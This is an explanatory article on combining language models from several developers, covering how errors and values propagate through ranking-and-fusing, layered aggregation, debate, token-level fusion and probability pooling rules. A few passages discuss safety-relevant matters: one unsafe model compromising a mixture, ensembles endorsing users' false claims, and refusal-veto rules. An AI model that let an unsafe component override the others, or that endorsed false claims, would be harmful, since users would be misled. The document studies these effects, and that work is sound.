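# Combining Language Models from Different Developers: Correlated Errors, Mixed Values and Group-Level Goals

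## What it means to combine models from different developers

A large language model is a program that produces text, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to theirs as assistants that answer questions. Some services now send one question to several of these models and return a single answer. Such a service is a mixed ensemble, which is a system that combines the outputs of models from two or more model families. A model family is the language models of one developer that share training data, methods or a base model. Anthropic's Claude models are one family, and OpenAI's GPT models are another. Engineers build mixed ensembles mostly to get better answers. The models may also weigh conflicting considerations differently, and it is not obvious how those differences carry over to the combined answer.

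*Fusion Router*, the documentation from OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, uses a request for the strongest arguments for and against carbon taxes as its example. By default, a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model each answer the request in parallel with the help of web search. A judge model then reads the three answers and lists the points on which all or most of them agree, the contradictions, the points that only some of them cover and what none of them addresses. Another call, to the same model as the judge unless the customer chooses otherwise, turns this list into the reply.

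Suppose the user then asks whether a country should adopt such a tax. One answer might give most weight to the burden on poor households, another to the cheapest way of cutting emissions, and a third to towns that depend on coal. The values in the final reply depend on several choices. OpenRouter chose the default panel. The judge decided which points counted as agreement, which OpenRouter treats as a sign of higher confidence. The writing model decided what to emphasize. In the standard setting, that model also receives the user's question and decides whether to call the panel at all. If it doesn't, the user gets an answer from only one model family, although the service advertises several.

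### How a model gets its dispositions

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to respond in a particular way to a certain kind of situation, such as adding a warning whenever someone asks about medicine doses. Dispositions come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which word comes next in a very large body of text. The model picks up facts from this text, along with the opinions and habits of argument common in it. In post-training, the model is adjusted further towards the behaviour the developer wants. For instance, people or other models rate candidate answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

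Several developers describe the behaviour they want in a document called a specification or constitution. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) attribute a model's character to both stages of training and say these documents influence it heavily. Model families could therefore differ because their developers wrote different documents, employed different raters and made different choices where the documents are vague. They could also behave similarly because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods.

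Zhang and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and put them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each answering alone. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. For most values, the models differed clearly by developer. Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility, Gemini stressed emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and xAI's Grok tended to favour efficiency. Results within developers were more mixed for business effectiveness and social equity. The requests were designed to make models disagree, so the figures do not measure how often models from different developers disagree in ordinary use. Google and xAI also had only one model each in the test, which makes it hard to tell whether their results are typical of the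 developer's models or specific to the one tested.

Models trained to follow the same specification can still respond differently. OpenAI trained its five models in the test to follow the same published document, but Zhang and colleagues collected 26,295 requests on which those five disagreed strongly.

On everyday questions, however, models from different developers often give the same answer. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports an experiment in which Cody Collier gathered 127,918 replies from 65 models made by 30 companies. Asked what to study, the models answered computer science 90 percent of the time. Asked where to put $10,000, they chose an index fund in 98 percent of the answers that named anything. When told to avoid the obvious answer, they switched to the same second choice. The experiment is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed, but an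 independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

Models from different developers can converge in their opinions as well as their advice. Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans* describes an informal test by the site ModelCompare in which twelve models gave their most controversial view of humanity up to three times each. Of the 35 responses, 29 made essentially the same complaint, that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. Claude Opus 5.5 answered once that people are kinder than they think, then made the common complaint in its other two answers.

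These findings are compatible. Models from nearly every family give the same answer when a question has a popular stock answer, but differences in their training can show when a request involves a conflict between two good things. A panel of models from three families may therefore offer three outlooks on one question and only one on the next.

### Errors, values and goals

An error is an answer that differs from the correct one. Suppose a user asks how much a carbon tax of $50 a tonne would raise on two billion tonnes of emissions, and a model answers $10 billion. The correct figure is $100 billion, and anyone can check it. If two other models answer correctly, a combination of the three can converge on the correct figure.

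A value is a disposition to favour one consideration over another when the two conflict. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One answer stressed social equity, and the other left pricing to the market. The answers differ over which consideration should count for more, so better income data would not show either to be mistaken. Both came from OpenAI models, so the disagreement was between models from the same developer. A single answer is weak evidence of a value, because a preference has to recur across many such conflicts before it counts as a disposition.

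Some cases involve questions of both fact and value. For example, all the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. That claim is factually false, but whether an assistant should write a persuasive essay for a false claim is a question of value. OpenAI's specification contains conflicting guidance on this, since the model is meant to be factually accurate but also to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

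Other researchers define values more broadly. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems in which several models act together, first defines values as a stable set of principles that guide attitudes and choices, then adds that practice and interaction keep reshaping them. The narrower definition has a practical advantage, because an observer can present the same conflict to a single model and to a mixed ensemble and compare how often each favors a given side.

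A goal is an outcome that a system works towards across varied circumstances, changing its means when one is blocked. Unlike a value, which can show in a single answer, a goal shows only over a series of actions. *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, a product page from Sakana AI, which sells a coordinator for other developers' models, describes a trial that comes close to an example. An agent running on the coordinator was asked to improve the training recipe of a small language model. In about 14 hours it ran 123 experiments, varying the model's depth, the learning rates and other settings, and kept only the changes that improved the model's predictions on text held back from training. The outcome stayed fixed while the means varied, but people had chosen the outcome and the surrounding software applied the rule about which changes to keep, so it is unclear how much of the persistence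 came from the models.

### What a mixed ensemble is not

A mixed ensemble most closely resembles a clone group, which consists of several instances of the same model. Clones can produce different outputs because a language model normally picks each word with some randomness. When they use search tools, a small early difference can lead to different sources and a different line of reasoning. Combining clones can therefore improve results even though they share one training history.

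Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, written for OpenRouter, compared a clone group with a mixed group on 100 research tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 58.8 percent. Two runs of Opus 4.8, fused by a further call to Opus 4.8, scored 65.5 percent. Replacing one of the two runs with GPT-5.5 raised the score to 67.6 percent. So 6.7 points of the 8.8-point gain came without a second model family. The remaining 2.1 points may be partly due to diversity, but GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on its own, at 60.0 percent. The figures come from a company that sells the product, and they measure the quality of research reports. Anyone who finds a change in the values of a mixed ensemble likewise has to check whether a clone group shows the same change.

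Routing software instead selects one model for each request. According to OpenRouter's *Fusion*, the company's Auto Router weighs the difficulty of the task against prices and benchmark results, and may switch models during a long session when progress stalls. Two users may get answers from different model families, but neither gets an answer that combines models unless the models pass work to each other. The same software can both route requests and combine models. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026), from an open-source project for running language models, describes a router that passes difficult requests to a stronger model and consults several models at once when their disagreement is useful.

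A "mixture of experts" is a single model, though the name can be confused with a panel of models. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating component that activates a few of them for each fragment of text. One developer trains the experts together, and they share the same post-training. They do not write separate answers, and an expert could not hold a conversation outside the network. A mixture-of-experts model therefore counts as one member of one model family, and it can be included in a panel like any other model.

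### Systems in use in 2026

OpenRouter released Fusion on 13 June 2026. In late November its default panel still consisted of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model, while a cheaper preset combined a smaller Gemini model with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A customer who switches presets to save money therefore also changes which developers' choices affect the answer. Many customers seem to choose their own panels, since the model with the largest share of Fusion's usage, GPT-5.6 Luna at 21.8 percent, was in none of the general presets OpenRouter listed.

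Microsoft combines GPT and Claude in Researcher, the research agent of its Copilot assistant. In the Critique setting, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT writes a report and Claude revises it to strengthen its structure and completeness, so the user receives a single report. In the Model Council setting, both models research the question independently, and the user receives both reports in full, with a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. Both settings were part of an early-access programme in August 2026.

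Sakana AI's Fugu falls between routing and mixing. The launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, describes it as a language model that the company trained to call other models in a pool, including further instances of itself. Customers can exclude particular developers from the pool, but a learned procedure determines which of the remaining models contribute and how. Fugu may therefore answer one request with a single model and the next with a mix of models from different developers.

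The operators' published tests mainly measure quality. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best earlier system on DRACO, the same set of research tasks that OpenRouter used. DRACO's graders score factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation and citations, but they don't separately score which side of a trade-off a report favours.

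### Two questions about the whole

Tests of that kind don't show what happens to the models' values when they are combined. In the carbon-tax case, the reply might average the three outlooks, let opposing leanings cancel out, present them side by side, or follow one model throughout. The outcome could depend on the models, the question, and the procedure for combining the answers. The procedure may matter a good deal, since Microsoft's two settings use the same two model families but produce very different outputs for the reader.

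Another question is whether a combined system can have goals that none of its component models has. Zeng and colleagues hold that values can arise from the interactions between models and change as the group organises itself. In their example, a group divides up roles in a way that produces a decentralised structure, and that structure embodies resistance to monopolies of power. But a structure can spread power widely without anything in the system working to keep it spread. To show that the system has a goal, researchers would have to show that it restores an outcome by other means after its usual means is blocked. They would also have to show that each component alone, given the same task and tools, does not do this. If groups made of copies of one model did it too, the goal would come from working in a group rather than from mixing model families.

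## How the answers of several models are combined

Mixed ensembles differ in when they combine the models' outputs. In a rank-and-fuse system, each model finishes its answer alone, and other software then picks the best answers and merges them. A layered system passes the finished answers to further models, which write new ones. In a debate, the models revise their own answers after receiving each other's. Token-level fusion combines outputs earliest, at every word or piece of a word, so no model finishes an answer of its own. The timing matters for values because it determines which component can drop or reword what a model contributed.

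### Ranking and fusing

*LLM-BLENDER* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) combined the answers of 11 open-source chat models, including Vicuna, Open Assistant and Alpaca. The models came from different developers, though some developers had built on the same base models. Vicuna gave the best answer most often, but on only 21 percent of requests.

All 11 models first answer the user's request separately. A small model named PairRanker then reads the request and two of the answers, and scores both answers. The gap between the scores measures how strongly PairRanker favours one answer. Jiang and colleagues had it read answers in pairs because good answers often differ only slightly, and a ranker that scores each answer alone can miss the difference. The order of the two answers can affect the scores, so the system runs every pair in both orders, which makes 110 comparisons for 11 answers.

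To turn the comparisons into a ranking, the system by default adds up the margins by which each answer beats or loses to all the others. Suppose answer A beats B and C by 0.2 points each, while B beats C by 3 points. A's total is 0.4 and B's is 2.8, so B ranks first. Counting wins instead would put A first, because it wins both its comparisons. Jiang and colleagues tried both methods and got better results from the margins. They also describe a procedure that carries the current winner forward from one comparison to the next and needs only ten comparisons.

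The request and the three highest-ranked answers then go to GenFuser, another small model. GenFuser writes a new answer, which may differ from all three.

Jiang and colleagues trained both small models on MixInstruct, a dataset they built with 110,000 requests and a reference answer for each. PairRanker learned to favour the candidate whose text was closer to the reference, and GenFuser learned to produce the reference from the candidates. About 93 percent of the reference answers came from ChatGPT or GPT-4. OpenAI's models therefore shaped what the system treats as a good answer, although none of them was among the models being combined.

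On 5,000 test requests, ChatGPT compared the outputs in pairs and ranked them. LLM-Blender's average rank was 3.01 (lower is better), against 3.90 for Open Assistant, the best single model. The answer that PairRanker ranked first averaged 3.20 without any fusing. Most of the improvement came from selecting among the models' answers, and the rest came from fusing them. ChatGPT also had the reference answers, so the test probably favoured outputs that resembled those of OpenAI's models.

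In such a system, the candidate answers reflect the values of all 11 models. Ranking then removes eight of the answers. If only one model's answer on a carbon tax gives weight to towns that depend on coal, and PairRanker ranks that answer fourth, GenFuser never receives that consideration. A system that stopped after ranking would return one model's answer unchanged, along with the values it reflects. GenFuser can instead combine considerations from several answers, change their emphasis or leave some out.

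Later systems often replace the trained ranker and fuser with a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. In the version that *Thomson* (2026) describes, this model receives the candidates in shuffled order and writes the final answer in one call, without first writing a comparison. Its instructions are to answer as if responding directly to the task and never mention the candidates, because phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" had appeared in earlier outputs. The result reads better, but users can no longer tell from the text whether the candidates disagreed.

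### Passing answers through layers

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines answers by instructing ordinary chat models, without training any new components. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, answer the user's request independently. Each model in the second layer receives the request and all of those answers, and writes a new answer. Further layers repeat this step with the newest answers, until a single model, the aggregator, writes the final one. The standard version has six proposers and three layers, so one request takes 13 model calls, six in each of the first two layers and one in the third.

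The proposers were Qwen1.5-110B and Qwen1.5-72B from Alibaba, LLaMA-3-70B from Meta, WizardLM-8x22B, Mixtral-8x22B and DBRX. Qwen1.5-110B was also the final aggregator. Although the ensemble was mixed, the Qwen family supplied a third of the proposals and all of the final text.

Every model after the first layer gets the same instruction to combine the responses into one high-quality answer, not just copy them, and to evaluate the information in them critically, "recognizing that some of it may be biased or incorrect". The word "biased" gives the aggregator a reason to drop value judgments as well as errors. If a proposer puts coal towns ahead of cheap emission cuts, the aggregator has to treat that as either a bias or a legitimate priority, and the instruction contains no test for telling them apart.

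Wang and colleagues tested the system mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests typical of real use. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length. The six-model system scored 65.1 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 51.3 percent for WizardLM alone and 43.9 percent for Qwen1.5-110B alone.

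A smaller test with two layers compared answers from six different models with six answers from Qwen1.5-110B, using Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator throughout. Combining the six models' answers scored 61.3 percent, while combining Qwen's own scored 56.7 percent. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity helps. But the score was 63.8 percent when WizardLM alone supplied the proposals, so strong proposals may explain as much of the gain as varied ones.

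The choice of aggregator affected the score more than the choice of proposer. With the same six proposers, the score ranged from 41.5 percent when DBRX wrote the final answer to 61.3 percent when Qwen1.5-110B did. With Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, the score ranged only from 53.3 to 63.8 percent, depending on which model supplied the proposals. These scores measure quality, but they are a good reason to check whether the aggregator also influences values.

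Wang and colleagues tested whether an aggregator does more than find the best proposal and restate it. They gave Qwen1.5-110B the same proposals and asked it only to name the best one. The answers it picked scored clearly lower than newly written ones, so the aggregator was doing more than selecting. The difference may come partly from merging the proposals and partly from Qwen attempting the question again, and the test can't separate these effects.

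The new answers tended to share more wording with the better proposals. For each request, Wang and colleagues measured how similar the final answer's text was to each of the six proposals, and compared that with the GPT-4 judge's rating of the proposal. Similarity rose with the rating under three different measures of textual similarity. This is only a correlation, and shared wording is weak evidence of whether the final answer adopted a proposal's priorities.

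In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". The judge gave WizardLM's answer a preference score of 0.99, Qwen1.5-110B's 0.35 and the other four zero. Qwen1.5-110B then wrote the combined answer, which included facts from WizardLM and LLaMA-3 and also scored 0.99. However, Wang and colleagues note that it strongly favoured Qwen's own content. One example can't show that this happens regularly, but a model's dispositions can affect the final answer twice when it both proposes and aggregates.

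The first proposals bring values into a layered system, and each later layer can change them. In the standard version, a consideration that only one proposer raised has to be kept by at least one of the six models in the second layer, and then by the aggregator. Later models can also introduce considerations that no proposal contained. The aggregator determines what the final answer says, since nothing checks its text against the proposals.

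Several versions from 2026 change what happens between the layers. In *Attention-MoA* (2026), the models criticise and refine each other's answers within a layer before passing them on, so they can challenge a value in an answer earlier. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) lets the final model trigger more reasoning if the answers so far don't settle the question. For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) limits the aggregator to correcting errors and has it keep the proposed answer if it finds none. This gives the aggregator less room to rewrite answers, at least where an error is easy to tell from a difference in priorities.

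Microsoft's Critique setting, in which Claude revises a report by GPT, amounts to two layers with one model in each. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reports that Critique would be the default when users leave model choice on automatic. According to Microsoft, Claude also favours reputable sources and ties key statements to citations. The draft reflects GPT's values, which Claude can filter through its judgement of what is reputable, and GPT doesn't revise the report after Claude.

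#### What the final writer leaves out

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, measured how much is lost when several models' answers are combined into one. In their mixed ensemble, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions from DRACO without search tools. xAI's Grok 4.6 then combined the answers in two separate calls. In the first, as analyst, it wrote structured notes on the three answers' claims, agreements, disagreements and sources. In the second, as writer, it produced the final answer from only the question and those notes. For comparison, Grok also combined the three answers directly in a single call.

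DRACO lists criteria for a good answer to each question. Wu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model check the three candidate answers, and then the final answers, against every criterion. The table gives the share of criteria that the final answer met, grouped by how many candidates met them.

| Candidates that met the criterion | Met after notes and writing | Met after one-call fusion |
|---|---|---|
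| All three | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The combined answer nearly always kept points common to all three answers, but it dropped about half of the points unique to one. Some of the dropped points may have been borderline, so a second check could easily have reached a different verdict. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the count with full marks only, the two-step method still kept just 54.9 percent of points from one candidate, compared with 98.7 percent of those from all three. This happened even though the analyst's instructions included a warning that agreement among candidates doesn't establish truth.

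The table measures whether quality points survive, not whether values do. If values behave similarly, a consideration that only one model family raises would be the most likely to be lost.

Grok's notes also show an aggregator introducing its own preference. For a question about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, GPT and Gemini did substantially better than Claude on the criterion requiring a ranking of providers. In its notes, Grok ruled out ranking two insurers as "best" without comparing their policy wording, and the final answer gave conditional advice instead. Grok chose caution over a firm recommendation, against the majority of the panel. This choice can be traced to the analyst through the notes, a record that a single-call fusion doesn't produce.

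### Debate

In a debate, each model can change its answer in response to the others. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that most later methods build on. Several agents, each of which calls a language model, first answer the question independently. They then receive each other's answers and revise their own, for one or more rounds. A majority vote or a judge model determines the final answer.

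Debate instructions can be very short. In a version that *UMAS* (2026) reproduces, an agent receives the others' latest answers and is told to use them carefully as additional advice and give an updated answer. At the end, a model is told to reason over the agents' final answers and produce a single answer. *UMAS* also gives the prompts of DyLAN, another debate method, which include a warning that the other agents may all be wrong and an instruction to score each other's solutions from 1 to 5.

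Zhang, Cui and colleagues use one debate to illustrate how agents can react to whether their answers match, with little attention to the reasoning behind them. The question was what feeling goes with having fun. Two agents answered "pleasure" and one answered "laughter". After the exchange, both agents that had chosen "pleasure" switched to "laughter", and the third switched to "pleasure". The majority answer changed, although every agent had merely restated the connection between fun and the other option. They don't name the models behind the agents, so the example can't show whether mixing model families makes such swaps more or less common.

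The basic debate methods normally run every agent on the same model, which makes the debaters a clone group. Zhang, Cui and colleagues turned these groups into mixed ensembles with a change they call Heter-MAD. Each time an agent produces an output, the system draws a model at random from a pool. In their tests, the pool held OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama3.1-70b, each with a probability of one half. The prompts, roles and rules for exchanging answers stayed the same, which made four existing debate methods easy to convert. Zhang, Cui and colleagues report higher average accuracy than the same methods achieved with the two models used separately.

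When each call draws one of two models at random, there is a one-in-four chance that three agents' first answers all come from the same model. Over six calls, the chance that a debate never mixes models is 1 in 32. An agent may also give its first answer with GPT and revise it with Llama. If its position changes, the other agents may have persuaded it, or the new model may have had a different disposition. Keeping the same model for each agent throughout would be better for studying how values move in a cross-family debate.

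When models debate, their values affect their first answers and can affect each revision. During the exchange, a model may adopt another's priorities or drop a consideration that no other model mentioned. A final vote discards the losing answer entirely, however close the count. Voting also requires answers that can match, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. Three essays on a carbon tax would almost never be identical, so a system that handles open questions usually needs a judge or an aggregator, whose own values then affect the outcome.

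Some debate methods don't count all votes equally. ReConcile, a 2023 debate method designed for use with different models, weights each vote by the model's confidence. In the prompt that *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) gives for ReConcile, each model rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1. If one developer's training leads its models to give higher ratings, those models get more influence over the result, whether or not their answers are better.

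### Fusing models token by token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from the model's vocabulary, a fixed list its developer chose before training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the list. Token-level fusion averages these probabilities across models, uses the average to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Engineers can give each model a weight, and the weighted arithmetic average is a form of linear pooling.

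Suppose two equally weighted models are asked whether a country should adopt a carbon tax, and the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No". Model A gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.2, so the average is 0.55. If the system samples from the average, it writes "Yes" 55 percent of the time. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes "Yes" every time, and model B's lower probability has no effect on that word. In either case, both models then continue from the same text. After a "Yes", model B helps write the argument for the tax, even though it gave "No" the higher probability.

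Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, proved that a system can sample from the average without running both models. It draws one model at random, in proportion to the weights, and samples the next token from that model alone. In the example, the probability of "Yes" is still 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Because only one model runs at each step, the method was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as ordinary averaging in their tests, and it performed about as well. The method is equivalent to averaging only for sampling, so a system that always takes the top token of the average can't use it as a replacement.

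Averaging of this kind can still produce a reply that firmly takes one side, with the 55-to-45 split visible only across many replies. Values affect the result through each model's probabilities and through the weights, which engineers can set directly. An early token can rule out an entire line of argument, even though no component rewrites a finished sentence.

The main technical obstacle is that developers build different vocabularies. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name "Sofia", which one model may write in pieces, beginning with "So", while another has a single token for the whole word. If the average favours "So", the second model has to continue from a fragment it wouldn't normally encounter there. Its probabilities become unreliable, it may produce garbled characters, and the errors build up over a long answer.

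Averaging can also miss agreement. When models have different vocabularies, a straightforward fix, used in *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (2024), is to merge the vocabularies into one list, choose a token from the averaged probabilities and convert it back into each model's own tokens. As *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains, each model is then assigned a probability of zero for any token its own vocabulary lacks. Suppose the first model gives "So" a probability of 0.9, and the second gives 0.9 to "Sofia", a token that only its vocabulary contains. The average gives each token about 0.45, as if the models disagreed, even though both are writing the same name.

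Other early systems translated between vocabularies. In *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) described each token by its similarity, within its own model, to tokens that all the models share. They averaged the models' outputs in this form, then searched for the matching probabilities in the vocabulary of one main model, usually the one that did best on trial questions. Their mixed ensembles improved modestly on all six benchmarks. An older approach that matched tokens by spelling scored only 18.5 percent on school mathematics problems when it combined two models, the better of which scored 53.9 percent alone.

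Even a good translation between vocabularies can fail over long answers. Yun and colleagues combined Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with InternLM3-8B on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that the models solve step by step. The models scored 72.4 and 74.8 percent on their own, but fusing them at every token with UniTE lowered the score to 59.6 percent. Yun and colleagues then had one model draft several tokens ahead and the other check the draft. Their system averages the models' predictions only where the preceding token ends at a point that both vocabularies share and the average might favour a different token from the drafter's. This raised the score to 77.6 percent, and in some of their experiments the method helped even when it fused fewer than 1 percent of the tokens.

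Skipping the fusion at some tokens affects the models' influence unevenly. It changes nothing when the average would have chosen the drafter's token anyway, but when the vocabularies don't line up, the drafter's token is kept regardless of the other model's probabilities. Yun and colleagues use the best-performing model as the drafter for accuracy, which also gives the dispositions of that model's family a built-in advantage.

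Other methods avoid fragments by combining different units. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) converts each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. Bytes are the small units in which computers store text, and they are the same for every model. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the models' vocabularies separate but requires their generated tokens to agree as written text. In *AdaFuse* (2026), each model generates a run of whole words, every model scores each run by how predictable it is to that model, and the system keeps the run with the best score. A phrase that expresses an unusual priority therefore has to be fairly predictable to the other models too, or the system drops it before generating the next words.

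## Averaging, cancelling, concatenating and dominance

A convenient way to compare a mixed ensemble with its components is to measure the same propensity in each. A propensity is the probability that a system behaves in a certain way when given a certain kind of request. If a model recommends a carbon tax in 80 of 100 replies to the same question, its propensity to recommend one is about 0.8. Counting an ensemble's replies gives an estimate of its propensity in the same way.

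An ensemble averages its components when its propensity lies between their lowest and highest propensities. Models at 0.4 and 0.8 might give an ensemble at 0.5 or 0.7, since an average can be weighted. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) call this condition Boundedness in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the rules for merging several people's probabilities into one, though their version also allows the lowest and highest values themselves.

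Cancelling requires a reference point, because a deviation is the distance between a propensity and some intended value. Deviations cancel when the ensemble's deviation is much smaller than those of its components. If the intended value is 0.5, models at 0.3 and 0.7 deviate in opposite directions, and an ensemble at 0.5 has no deviation. On a factual question the reference point is the correct answer, but on a question of value someone has to choose it.

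Concatenating keeps every component's contribution. A fused answer does this if it lists the caveats of all three models, and so does Microsoft's Model Council when it gives the user both reports in full. A yes-or-no decision can't include several contributions, so the nearest equivalent is a rule under which any one component can trigger a given outcome. For example, a service might block a request if any of its models refuses.

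Dominance means that one component, or the aggregator, determines the result whatever the other components contribute. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes the limiting case as a dictatorship, in which one member has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0. To establish dominance, an observer would have to change the other models' answers and find that the output stayed the same. A single match between the output and one model's answer isn't enough, because the ensemble might have reached that answer anyway.

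### When averaging cancels

When engineers average the outputs of several models, the models' errors sometimes cancel. Suppose two models estimate the revenue from the carbon tax in the earlier example, where the correct figure is $100 billion. If they answer $80 billion and $120 billion, the average is correct. If both answer $120 billion, the average is $20 billion too high.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) gives a formula for how diversity affects a combination's error. For squared errors and a simple average, the combination's error equals the members' average error minus their spread, meaning their average squared distance from the combined answer. Suppose the correct answer is 100. If two models answer 80 and 120, their average error and their spread are both 400, so the combined error is zero. If both answer 120, the spread is zero and the combined error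 is 400. If they answer 110 and 130, the average error is 500 and the spread is 100, so the combined error is again 400. Averaging removes only a fifth of the error in this last case because both models err in the same direction.

The same arithmetic applies to deviations in values. If one developer's training makes a model too cautious and another's makes a model too permissive, averaging brings the result closer to the intended level of caution. Averaging also shrinks independent random deviations, typically by half with four models of similar variability, but it does not reduce a bias that all the models share.

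### Four rules and one example

Suppose three models show an unwanted behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false claim, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.001 and 0.001. In the table, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are these probabilities, and each q is 1 − p, the probability that the model does not show the behaviour. The two pooling rules weight the models equally.

| Rule | Probability that the ensemble shows the behaviour | Result |
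|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3 | 3.4% |
| Logarithmic pooling | g / (g + h), where g = ∛(p₁p₂p₃) and h = ∛(q₁q₂q₃) | 0.48% |
| Majority vote | p₁p₂q₃ + p₁q₂p₃ + q₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂p₃ | 0.02% |
| Any component suffices | 1 − q₁q₂q₃ | 10.2% |

Both pooling rules average, since their results lie between 0.1 and 10 percent, but linear pooling still leaves the ensemble 34 times as likely to misbehave as either of the better models. The majority vote comes closest to cancelling, since it misbehaves less often than every component. When one misbehaving component is enough to make the ensemble misbehave, the ensemble is slightly worse than its worst member. The figures for the majority vote and the one-component case hold only if the models misbehave independently. If the better models misbehaved only when the worst model did, and never both at once, the vote would fail ten times as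 often, in 0.2 percent of cases.

Linear pooling is equivalent to picking one model at random, so Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, call it a random dictatorship and point out that no member can veto an outcome. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, show that one unsafe model can compromise a plain mixture. A rule based on the median of the models' probabilities resists a minority of unsafe members, and in the example it gives 0.1 percent. The practical method they develop from this idea sometimes returns no answer when the models' probabilities overlap too little.

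Under logarithmic pooling, any member can veto an outcome by assigning it a probability of exactly zero, because the method multiplies the members' probabilities together. Lee and colleagues explain the difference from linear pooling using Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of P from Q is the sum, over all outcomes, of P × log(P/Q), and it becomes very large when P gives weight to an outcome that Q almost rules out. Logarithmic pooling minimises the average divergence of the pool from each member, so the pool has to give little probability to any outcome that a member almost rules out. Linear pooling minimises the average divergence of each member from the pool, so the pool has to give some probability to any outcome to which a member assigns high probability.

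With more than two options, logarithmic pooling can give an option a probability outside the range of those the component models gave it. Suppose model A gives 49 percent each to a carbon tax and tradable permits and 2 percent to direct regulation, while model B gives 49 percent each to regulation and permits and 2 percent to a tax. Linear pooling leaves permits at 49 percent. Logarithmic pooling raises them to 71 percent, because one of the models gives each alternative only 2 percent. In a more extreme example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), linear pooling gives an outcome 49.98 percent and logarithmic pooling gives it 94.6 percent.

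The result also depends on how the options are divided. If the only options were permits and everything else, both models would give permits 49 percent, and so would the logarithmic pool. Elkin and Pettigrew show the same effect with two weather forecasts, where the pooled chance of a dry day changes when light and heavy rain count as separate outcomes.

Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. They recommend logarithmic pooling when the members share the same information but interpret it differently. When each member has private information, they recommend multiplying the probabilities and rescaling, because separate pieces of evidence reinforce each other. If three independent experts each start at 50 percent and arrive at 90, multiplying gives more than 99 percent, while linear and logarithmic pooling both give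 90.

Dietrich and List write about opinions on facts. If two models rank equity and efficiency differently, that doesn't mean each has separate evidence about which ranking is correct. So the argument that linear pooling is a fair procedure applies to values more easily than the arguments about evidence do.

A majority vote reduces independent errors only if each model is usually right, and it can strengthen a leaning that most of the models have. If three models each independently show an unwanted behaviour 60 percent of the time, a majority vote produces it 64.8 percent of the time.

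Letting any single component determine the outcome makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If any model's refusal blocks a request, a harmful reply gets through only when all three models comply. If the models acted independently, that would happen once in ten million requests with the probabilities in the example. But if each model also refused 5 percent of harmless requests, the ensemble would refuse about 14 percent of them.

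### Three hard cases

Suppose one model favours higher public spending in 80 percent of its replies and another does so in 20 percent. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 50 percent, so the leanings cancel across many replies, but an individual reader may still get a one-sided answer. An essay that presents both cases is balanced within a single reply, but it concatenates the two positions and may leave the reader without a recommendation.

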